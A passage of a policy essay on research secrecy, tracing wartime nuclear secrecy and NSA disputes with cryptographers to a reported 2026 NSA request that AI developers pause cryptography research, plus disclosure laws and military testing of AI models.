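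Breit's committee let harmless papers through and expected to publish the others eventually, with their original dates. The physicists kept to this plan. APS News (2024) reproduces a March 1946 letter in which the editor of the *Physical Review* forwards the withheld papers for publication. A delay that preserves a paper's original date harms a scientist much less than a ban, although Szilard thought that young physicists should also get extra pay for waiting. The field as a whole still published much less. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy.

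### The Army's compartments and the 1946 Act

The Army took over the bomb project in 1942, and General Leslie Groves divided its knowledge into compartments. He wanted each person to know everything the job required and nothing else. This was a much bigger change than Breit's committee had made, since physicists working on fission could still read one another's withheld papers under the committee's system. Now a chemist at one site might not know what another site was producing or why, and some plant workers did not know the hazards of what they handled.

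J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons design laboratory at Los Alamos, won an exception to the compartment rules that let his scientific staff discuss the whole problem at a regular colloquium. Nobody measured how much the compartments slowed work elsewhere, but Groves's willingness to make an exception for the hardest design problems suggests that he knew they hindered it.

After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created the category Restricted Data, which covers the manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of their special materials. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes such information as "born classified". An official must decide to classify most secrets, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is an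 academic with no government funding.

The government tested this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how hydrogen bombs work. A court blocked the article even though the writer had used public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, which the law could not make secret again.

Fear of a German bomb, not defense ties, caused the first wave of nuclear secrecy. Physicists would probably have withheld the same papers if the Army had never become involved. The state later imposed the compartments and the permanent legal ban, which turned a temporary arrangement that scientists ran themselves into one they could not end.

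### Did hiding the graphite result slow Germany?

The strongest claim made for the physicists' secrecy concerns a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The kind of reactor Fermi wanted needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, which is nearly pure carbon, might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, also asked him to.

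In January 1941 two German physicists, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, reported that carbon absorbed far more neutrons than a reactor could tolerate. The German program gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart argues that the American figure for carbon's absorption could have corrected the German error, and that publishing it "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

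*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) undermines much of this story. Both sides used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, so all the wartime measurements of absorption were unreliable, including Fermi's. The main difference was the graphite itself, which American manufacturers could make from exceptionally pure petroleum coke. The Siemens graphite that Bothe tested contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, than any graphite Fermi considered. It really was unsuitable for a reactor, so dropping it was reasonable given Germany's shortages and wartime priorities.

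Publishing the American number might have persuaded German officials that better graphite was worth paying for, though it would not have given them that graphite. I think this is the part of Weart's argument that is still sound.

 

According to Smyth, the Americans still did not know in June 1940 whether they could get pure enough materials. A low published figure would have encouraged anyone facing the same problem, so withholding it probably denied Germany a useful hint, though poor materials and low priority caused most of the delay.

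The secrecy also misled scientists in friendly countries. French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 favored heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thinks the American measurement could have redirected them too. The lack of published papers also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. In 1942 he noticed that American journals had stopped printing fission research, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program.

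### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

Until the 1970s, the NSA had American cryptography largely to itself. Then, in 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never shared a secret communicate privately over an open line. The NSA accepted that they had used no classified material. It still "regarded the technique as classified," according to an internal agency history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) draws on.

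In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell. He warned that arms export rules covered cryptography and that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that a Senate committee found he had acted on his own initiative.

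Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal, but that the university could not go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against letting students present, since Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. So at the symposium in October, Hellman presented two students' papers while they stood on stage with him. The government did nothing, and the research came out as planned despite the letter.

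The secrecy orders of 1978 had more legal force. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described its principles to anyone except federal agents. The order included no reason, end date or way to appeal. Carl Nicolai and fellow engineers in Seattle received another for an inexpensive voice scrambler that they hoped to sell. Both cases caused a public outcry. The government lifted Davida's order in June and the Seattle order in October.

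### Admiral Inman's voluntary review

Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become the NSA's director just as Meyer sent his letter, asked an internal panel what to do. The panel said he could do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary methods. Corrigan-Gibbs finds that Inman first sought a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. The agency's history calls his bill "dead on arrival" because Congress and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over trade and research.

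In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. Pierce (1984) points out in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that this advice was not binding, and the NSA continued to read the rules more broadly.

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group in 1980 that included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge the need for secrecy. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency would explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people,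 two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could publish regardless of the outcome.

Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. Inman soon gave him some reason for that fear. By early 1982 Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, had twice warned scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practice it themselves, according to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982).

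Wallerstein counts about 46 papers that had gone through the review by 1982. The NSA saw a security problem in two of them, and the parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. But Pierce writes that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the system. The figures fit Wallerstein's account better, since he puts the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year. Pierce took his phrase from a book published in 1982, when the system was still new. However, MIT routinely sent all its cryptography results to the NSA, so a few cooperative institutions may have supplied much of the total.

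By 1989 the NSA said it approved about 93 percent of the papers it received, according to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989). The article also describes a paper that the review did not stop from circulating. Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from the 1977 symposium, had written a paper on fast encryption software at Xerox. Xerox officials said the NSA had asked the company not to publish it, while the NSA said it had no record of reviewing it. A computer consultant, John Gilmore, obtained a copy and sent it to more than 8,000 sites.

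People close to Xerox had told Gilmore that the company was protecting its business with the NSA. Xerox's research chief denied this and said it was a business decision unrelated to NSA pressure. The evidence doesn't settle who was right. Of the disputes over cryptography in this period, this one most resembles the situation of an AI developer today, because a company with government customers can withhold a paper for their sake without being ordered to, and outsiders will find that very hard to prove.

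Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. But the National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect, that the NSA had requested few changes, and that academic research seemed to have suffered no long-term chilling effect. The review probably stopped mattering without anyone abolishing it. It had suited a field of a few dozen people, most of whom knew one another, and a single agency that understood their work, but it could not cover a worldwide industry.

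### Influence through grants and standards

The NSA had more lasting influence through money and technical standards. It already reviewed cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research. In 1980 it warned the foundation that publishing the results of two proposals, from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would harm national security, and suggested that the researchers discuss NSA funding instead. The foundation funded both, but added a clause to Adleman's grant that let it hold potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest.

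The NSA's record on standards is mixed. It tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and businesses used widely, from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. A shorter key is easier to find by trying every possibility. But according to the National Research Council, some of the NSA's changes seem to have strengthened the standard against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that few people knew about at the time. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept what it knew of the method secret, and academics did not publish it until about 1990. The NSA's advice made the standard's users safer, but designers of other codes kept building systems that the attack could break.

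Inman later conceded he had overestimated the danger. Few people outside governments bought strong encryption in the early years, so the NSA lost less foreign intelligence than it had expected. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could get good encryption into use.

### What wartime patents reveal about the cost

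Neither dispute led anyone to measure how much secrecy harms a field. The best available estimate comes from patents. Between 1940 and 1945, the US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders. Gross (2019) explains in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* that each order halted the examination of an application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing abroad. The orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the government cancelled nearly all of them when the war ended.

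The program's sudden cancellation created a natural experiment, since an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 might stay secret for only a few months. If secrecy holds back later inventors, they should build less on the inventions that were hidden longest. Citations in later patents are a rough measure of this. Secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Secret Patents Filed in 1945 Were Cited 15 Percent More* (2019).

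Some of that gap could reflect other differences between the inventions of 1940 and those of 1945, since technology advanced quickly during the war. The 15 percent is therefore a rough estimate of the effect of five years of secrecy.

Gross (2022) finds in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that firms that received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and that the change lasted until at least 1960. The orders also made it harder to bring inventions to market. However, they did keep sensitive technology out of public view, according to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*. Patent citations cannot show whether this delayed Germany or Japan.

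Evidence from patents also may not apply fully to research papers. Companies file patents to win an exclusive right to sell something, and a secrecy order takes that right away, so some firms may have changed fields to protect their income. A physicist who withholds a paper mainly loses credit, which Breit's committee could preserve by dating the paper. Papers are also harder to suppress. Hellman remarked that researchers barred from publishing would "give 100 talks" first. For both reasons, Gross's estimates may overstate the harm to an academic field. They are probably more accurate for AI developers, which have products to sell and can choose which research to pursue.

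### Two ways of keeping research open

By the early 1980s, the argument over cryptography had become part of a wider alarm about Soviet access to American technology. A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of this technology, but that little of it came through universities and open scientific communication. In September 1985, President Reagan adopted that finding in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

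The White House (1985) directive says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over such research when it is federally funded, the government must use classification, and agencies should consider whether to classify before they award funding. Researchers can therefore learn before they start whether the government means to classify their results. The directive also discourages agencies from using vaguer labels to restrict research they cannot justify classifying. The Pentagon later reaffirmed the policy for the fundamental research it funds, in a memorandum published as AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

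The protection has large gaps. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and it expressly excludes proprietary research and industrial development. It also allows restrictions under other laws, including export controls and the Invention Secrecy Act, so it would not have protected Davida from his secrecy order. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, identified a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum that the administration could use to reassert control. The directive gives AI companies very little protection because they pay for most of their own research and keep much of it private.

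MIT had tried to protect openness by keeping classified work off campus. In the late 1960s the Pentagon funded unclassified research on campus and mostly classified work at two off-campus laboratories, Lincoln and Instrumentation. MIT's administrators had almost no control over which projects the laboratories took on, according to TIME's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*. The Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon nuclear missiles, and students and faculty protested the missile work.

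In 1969 a 22-member panel recommended that MIT keep both the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory and shift them toward domestic and social problems. That October MIT's president, Howard Johnson, said that the missile guidance contract would not be renewed, but he warned that MIT might have to cut its ties with the laboratories if it could not find enough money for the change (The Harvard Crimson, 1969). In May 1970 he announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory (The Harvard Crimson, *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*). MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, and the Instrumentation Laboratory became fully independent as Draper Laboratory on July 1, 1973 (Draper Laboratory, 1998).

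The separation helped MIT keep classified missile work apart from a campus where people could publish freely, but it did not reduce that work. By letting the Instrumentation Laboratory go, MIT also lost its best chance of changing what the laboratory did. Wiltshire, in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, reported in 1980 that nuclear guidance systems dominated Draper's priorities and that many nearby scholars still had links to it. Lincoln Laboratory also remained deeply involved in defense. According to MIT News, a committee that MIT formed in 1986 found that the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program, paid for a major fraction of Lincoln's research but a minor fraction of research on campus.

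### When secrecy delays rivals

Secrecy delayed rivals most when few groups could do the work and all of them agreed to withhold their results. In early 1939 only two groups were running the crucial neutron experiment, and one group's refusal defeated Szilard's plan for secrecy. By mid-1940 the plan needed only American cooperation, and the fall of France had persuaded most of the doubters.

The value of secrecy also depends on how hard the secret is to rediscover. The carbon measurement required skill, equipment and unusually pure material, so a rival could not easily reproduce it. Public-key cryptography required mathematicians and a good idea. British government cryptographers had found it in secret by the early 1970s, and American academics found it independently within a few years. British secrecy gained very little time, and the discovery went largely unused until the Americans published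 it.

Restricting publication harms a field most when people outside government need the knowledge to protect themselves. Civilians in 1940 didn't need bomb designs for protection, but by the late 1970s banks needed good encryption. The NSA's 2026 request that AI developers pause cryptography research falls somewhere between these cases, because few companies have models capable of this research but many people depend on the codes it might break. A pause could give those people time to replace weak codes before an attacker finds the same flaws. If nobody uses the time to fix the codes, or if a rival's model is only months behind, the pause mostly keeps defenders uninformed.

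## Are defense agencies changing what AI developers publish?

AI developers had been publishing less for years before the Pentagon contracts of 2025, so a decline in openness since then is by itself weak evidence that the contracts caused it. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In February 2019 it described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built their own copy.

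Commercial reasons mattered more once models became products. OpenAI cited competition and safety for the gaps in its GPT-4 report, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition mattered more at the time. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told researchers to start holding back papers until Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and requiring more approvals. Google signed its Pentagon prototype agreement three months later.

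Developers were therefore already publishing few technical secrets that a defense agency could suppress. They still published a lot about what their models could do, including the new mathematics and science the models produced. The NSA has intervened in one part of that work, cryptography.

### The findings and the request to pause

In 2026, tests of unreleased models found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used internet encryption, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) later disclosed in a joint statement. Each company had made its own discoveries and reported them to the US government. VandeHei says the private talks date back to the summer and that Google took part to a lesser extent. All three companies told the NSA and CAISI that their progress on the underlying mathematics was much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough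 computing power.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report of December 3 summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Three days later, Reuters also named Google, in a report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic reportedly paused in October and Google in November, but for OpenAI there is only a November 30 report that it had "recently" paused.

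### What Anthropic published during the pause

On November 30, in the middle of this reported pause, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, seem to be very hard even for the future quantum computers that could break most of today's public-key encryption. NIST has therefore based several of its new "post-quantum" standards on lattices. These standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes the encryption more efficient but may also give an attacker something to exploit.

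Anthropic's main result is a quantum attack that exploits the pattern. If the number of structured components is fixed and each has size *n*, the attack takes roughly *n*^O(log *n*) steps. Cryptographers had believed the number of steps an attacker needs would grow much faster with *n*, so larger components add less security than they thought.

The standards are safe for now. They keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the attack needs much more computation. Anthropic had shown the results to several outside cryptographers on November 16, and their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers. The panel estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the two main standards. It expects the attack to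 improve soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break a real system. Other results in the set strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

The panel also asked AI developers to report what they had tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are valuable evidence in cryptography because people trust a code mainly for having survived them. A company that stops work or classifies it can't supply that evidence.

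### A warning without the details

On December 2, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. They said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. In its own, more alarming release, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat", in a passage that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. It told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

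Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, backed the call that day. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, described such a warning as "quite rare" in an interview with Paoletto for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The warning was a gain in openness, because a codebreaking agency had told the public that some codes in everyday use were weaker than people thought. VandeHei writes that it came sooner than the companies had expected and that all three welcomed it.

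Nobody in government has named the weak algorithms, though. On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) points out that this statement appears to cover only the published lattice work, not the private disclosures.

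Outsiders have tried to work out what is being kept secret. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods behind most web encryption, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was "broken", a term cryptographers sometimes use when an attack is merely faster than it should be. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

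If these guesses are right, the secrecy has protected less than it was meant to, because a capable attacker can follow the same clues. Administrators have to plan an expensive replacement based on rumors, and Soghoian worries that rushing it could take important systems offline.

### What is confirmed and what is not

The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI published on December 5 is the best public evidence of how far the government has influenced them. In it, they described "close consultation on what to disclose and when". They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

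The companies did not mention a pause, but they said they were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Blocking internal models from this work is a step toward pausing it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, one of the companies affected, went further on a podcast broadcast the next day, when he said the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". His statement endorses government control, but it does not confirm that the NSA asked anyone to stop.

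| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses and reported them | Both companies; US agencies confirm disclosures by AI companies |
| The government was consulted on what to disclose and when | Both companies |
| The companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | VandeHei, naming no source |
| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed people, in several news reports |
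| Google stopped in November | Two unnamed people, in Geo News |
| Anthropic stopped in October | One unnamed person, in Geo News |
| The NSA has proposed clearances and a first look at findings | Two unnamed people, in Geo News |

The pause is probably real. Three news organisations reported it within four days, and none of the companies has denied it. However, the news organisations may have relied on some of the same sources, and later accounts such as Soghoian's add no independent support because they take the claim from Reuters.

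The proposed rules are less certain but would matter more. They would require clearances for sensitive work, let the NSA see any significant code-breaking result first, and make companies limit what their customers could discover with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant these as formal requirements or who would enforce them. If they were formal requirements, they would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

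### Would the companies have kept quiet anyway?

Ordinary security practice can explain much of the silence. Under responsible disclosure, researchers normally report a flaw privately to the people who can fix it and publish the details only after they have had time to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI would very likely have withheld their methods under that custom even without ties to a defense agency. Anthropic's decision to publish the lattice attack also fits the custom, because the attack threatens no system in use. The level of danger accounts for what the company released and what it withheld at least as well as any known NSA request does.

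Requiring a researcher to stop looking for flaws, or giving an intelligence agency the first look at everything found, would go beyond responsible disclosure and change the publication norm. But the claims that these things have happened are the two that rest on anonymous sources.

The dates leave some doubt about whether the NSA's request caused even the pause. The New York Times reported that the request came "in recent weeks", while Reuters' source said Anthropic had been holding back since October. The two accounts are compatible if the Times used "recent weeks" loosely. Otherwise, Anthropic may have stopped first, and the request may only have formalized what the company was already doing.

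Defense contracts also seem to have had little to do with it. Anthropic has had no Pentagon revenue to protect since it was shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain in the dispute over its usage limits, yet it still deferred to a Pentagon agency, and its pause is the earliest reported. Perhaps it hoped to repair relations, feared what else the government could do to it, or agreed that the findings were dangerous. Whatever the reason, cutting a developer's contracts would not free it from this kind of influence.

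### The case for holding back

One argument for restriction is the risk of theft. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei, who adds that the companies are responsible for their own security. Each further result makes a theft more valuable. The thief would also be able to read old messages, because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. New encryption would not protect those messages, since it covers only what people send after they install it.

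Defenders also need time to replace vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace theirs in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. If two of the world's most capable technology companies need until then, hospitals, banks and city governments will need longer. Publishing an attack before they finish would expose them to anyone able to run it.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

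In her 2026 essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes closer coordination between AI developers, security agencies and cryptographers. She considers responsible disclosure of a discovery essential when people need time to respond, but she opposes slowing discovery itself.

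Goldwasser reasons that nobody can prove outright that most practical codes are secure, so people come to trust them through years of open attempts to break them. AI makes those attempts much more powerful, and can also help establish how much effort an attack would need. She also argues that nobody can count on mathematical discoveries staying inside one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop, an adversary may find the same weakness anyway, and the defenders will learn of it later. The essay discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and many people without one agree with her.

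In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the essay's point that slowing research will not stop adversaries. This is an odd point for two companies that have reportedly just slowed down to endorse, and it reads like a polite objection to the NSA. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts argue that controls on research would harm national security. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

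One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause has already used up about two thirds of the lead, though this is only a rough guide because a lead in general ability may not be the same as a lead in code-breaking. The other source said that the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who would then be forbidden to read it.

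### What would settle the argument

It would be most useful to know whether a weaker model can find the same flaws. The NSA or CAISI could test this by giving the best openly available Chinese model the same problem and plenty of computing power. If it succeeded, the pause would be protecting almost nothing. A clear failure would suggest that the secret is safe for a while, but models are improving so quickly that the agency would need to repeat the test every few months.

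Whether a pause in research is justified also depends on which research has stopped. Users of RSA and elliptic curves already know they should move to other systems, so new attacks on the old ones would help thieves a lot and defenders little. Finding flaws in the post-quantum systems that everyone is being told to adopt would mostly help defenders, especially if it happens this year, before those systems are fully installed. A pause limited to the old systems is therefore fairly easy to defend, but a pause on all cryptography research is not. The reports don't make clear which one the NSA asked for, although Google has reportedly halted all its cryptography research.

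Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. The agency both protects American codes and reads foreign ones, as it did during its dispute with academic cryptographers in the 1970s. If it was already using these flaws, secrecy would partly serve its own eavesdropping, and the public should give less weight to its judgment about the danger. Its early warning counts in its favor if the flaws were new to it.

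The last thing to watch is how quickly organisations replace their encryption while the research is on hold.

### What the disclosure laws leave out

Three laws require AI developers to disclose something about safety, and all three make some exception for national security. The European Union's AI Act has the broadest exemption. Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so a version built only for a defense ministry is probably exempt, but a model that ordinary customers also use is still covered. The same article also excludes research and testing on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Anthropic and OpenAI made their cryptography findings with unreleased models, so this second exclusion would have covered the research even without any military interest.

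California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no general military exemption. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, but it allows for the federal government in three places:

- Developers may redact these documents to protect "the national security of the United States", as well as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.
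- The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal agency.
- Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government".

The contract provision could be the most important because it lets a federal agency and a company override a state disclosure duty through terms the public may never see. The definition of risk also matters because the Pentagon's agreements allow "all lawful purposes" or something close to it, so a developer need not tell Californians how a lawful military use of its model might end in disaster.

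New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 let developers redact "information otherwise controlled by state or federal law", which would include classified information. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, so it probably lets developers redact similar information.

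The cryptography findings could be kept secret without any of these exemptions. The three laws cover the risks of a company's models and accidents the models cause. They do not require a company to publish a flaw its model finds in someone else's mathematics. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Those summaries might touch on code-breaking, but they are not for the public. The US framework for classified testing of new models is itself unpublished, so it does not provide public disclosure either.

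SB 53 gives outsiders one way to notice a change. A developer that redacts a document must describe the "character and justification" of what it removed, as far as the reason for the secrecy permits, and must keep the full text for five years. If companies with classified contracts begin to cite national security where they used to cite trade secrets, readers will be able to notice the shift without seeing the redacted text.

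## How does safety testing change when a model is made for military users?

A system card describes how a developer tested a model before releasing it to the public. If the developer then modifies the model for the armed forces, those tests are no longer enough to show whether it is safe, because the users, the tasks and the consequences of a mistake have changed. The Pentagon has a much older testing tradition than AI developers do, but it developed that tradition for weapons and has only begun to adapt it to language models.

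### Testing the model or testing the task

Developers start with the model and list the worst things someone might do with it, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. They then measure how much the model would help. They also check how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones, and they pay people to try to get around its safeguards. They summarise the results in the model's system card. The developer decides which harms to test for and how much danger to accept.

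Military test and evaluation starts with officials defining what a system must do, who will operate it and where, and how reliable it must be. In developmental testing, testers look for faults while engineers are still building the system. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions while someone plays an enemy trying to defeat it, and evaluators from outside the program judge whether it did its job.

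The same result can count as a pass in a developer's safety testing and a failure in military testing. A model that can't write working attack code passes a developer's test for dangerous cyber abilities but is useless to a military cyber unit. A system card that reports good safety results is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform military tasks reliably.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is an example of the military approach. It requires testers to show that an autonomous weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt to it. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask its operator for more input. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. Many weapons that choose their own targets also need approval from three senior officials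 before development and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive this in an emergency.

The directive sets no failure rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for setting minimum reliability. Emil Michael, who currently holds that post, also negotiated with Anthropic over its usage limits. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, noticed that the latest revision softened one requirement. Testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works, rather than "ensure" that it does. The new wording is weaker but more accurate, since no amount of testing can rule out failure.

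Most military uses of language models probably fall outside the directive. It doesn't cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons, so a model that summarises intercepted messages is likely exempt even if an officer later uses the summary to pick a target. The rules are also changing. NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum on military AI, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress is considering a bill that would write some of the testing rules into law and make the Pentagon share details of its AI safety tests with lawmakers, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

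A separate manual, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers operational tests of AI whether or not a weapon is involved. As first issued, it excluded generative AI, which includes every large language model, until test procedures for it "mature". So the Pentagon's main AI testing manual did not apply to the prototypes it bought from the four developers seven months later.

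The manual's methods would still improve on common practice in the AI industry. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developer never sees, so that nobody can train a model to pass. They should also get access to the training data and the trained model. Under the July 2025 agreements, the Pentagon may give developers test datasets. This is compatible with the manual, which also provides for shared test data, but only if the Pentagon holds back another set for the final test.

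### Staff cuts and the July 2025 awards

On May 27, 2025, about seven weeks before the Pentagon announced those awards, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the office that oversees operational testing. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected how quickly new systems reached the troops. The office had 94 staff. The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

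The office has since regained some of these posts. Authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors. The unit that assesses cybersecurity has nine of its former ten posts. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, which the auditors attribute to several factors, including the lost staff.

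The staff cuts probably had little effect on how the Pentagon tested its AI prototypes. The office's firmest legal duties concern major weapons programs, and the AI prototypes are much smaller, so the office might not have examined them even with a full staff. The cuts could matter more later, because the office wrote the AI testing manual and would have to develop the missing procedures for generative AI with about half its former civilian posts.

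Officials said very little about testing when they made the awards. A reporter for DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* asked the CDAO what it had done beforehand to show that the four companies' models could be trusted for military work. A defense official answered that the Pentagon "will assess both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping and that it was "exercising risk management practices", but declined to answer follow-up questions.

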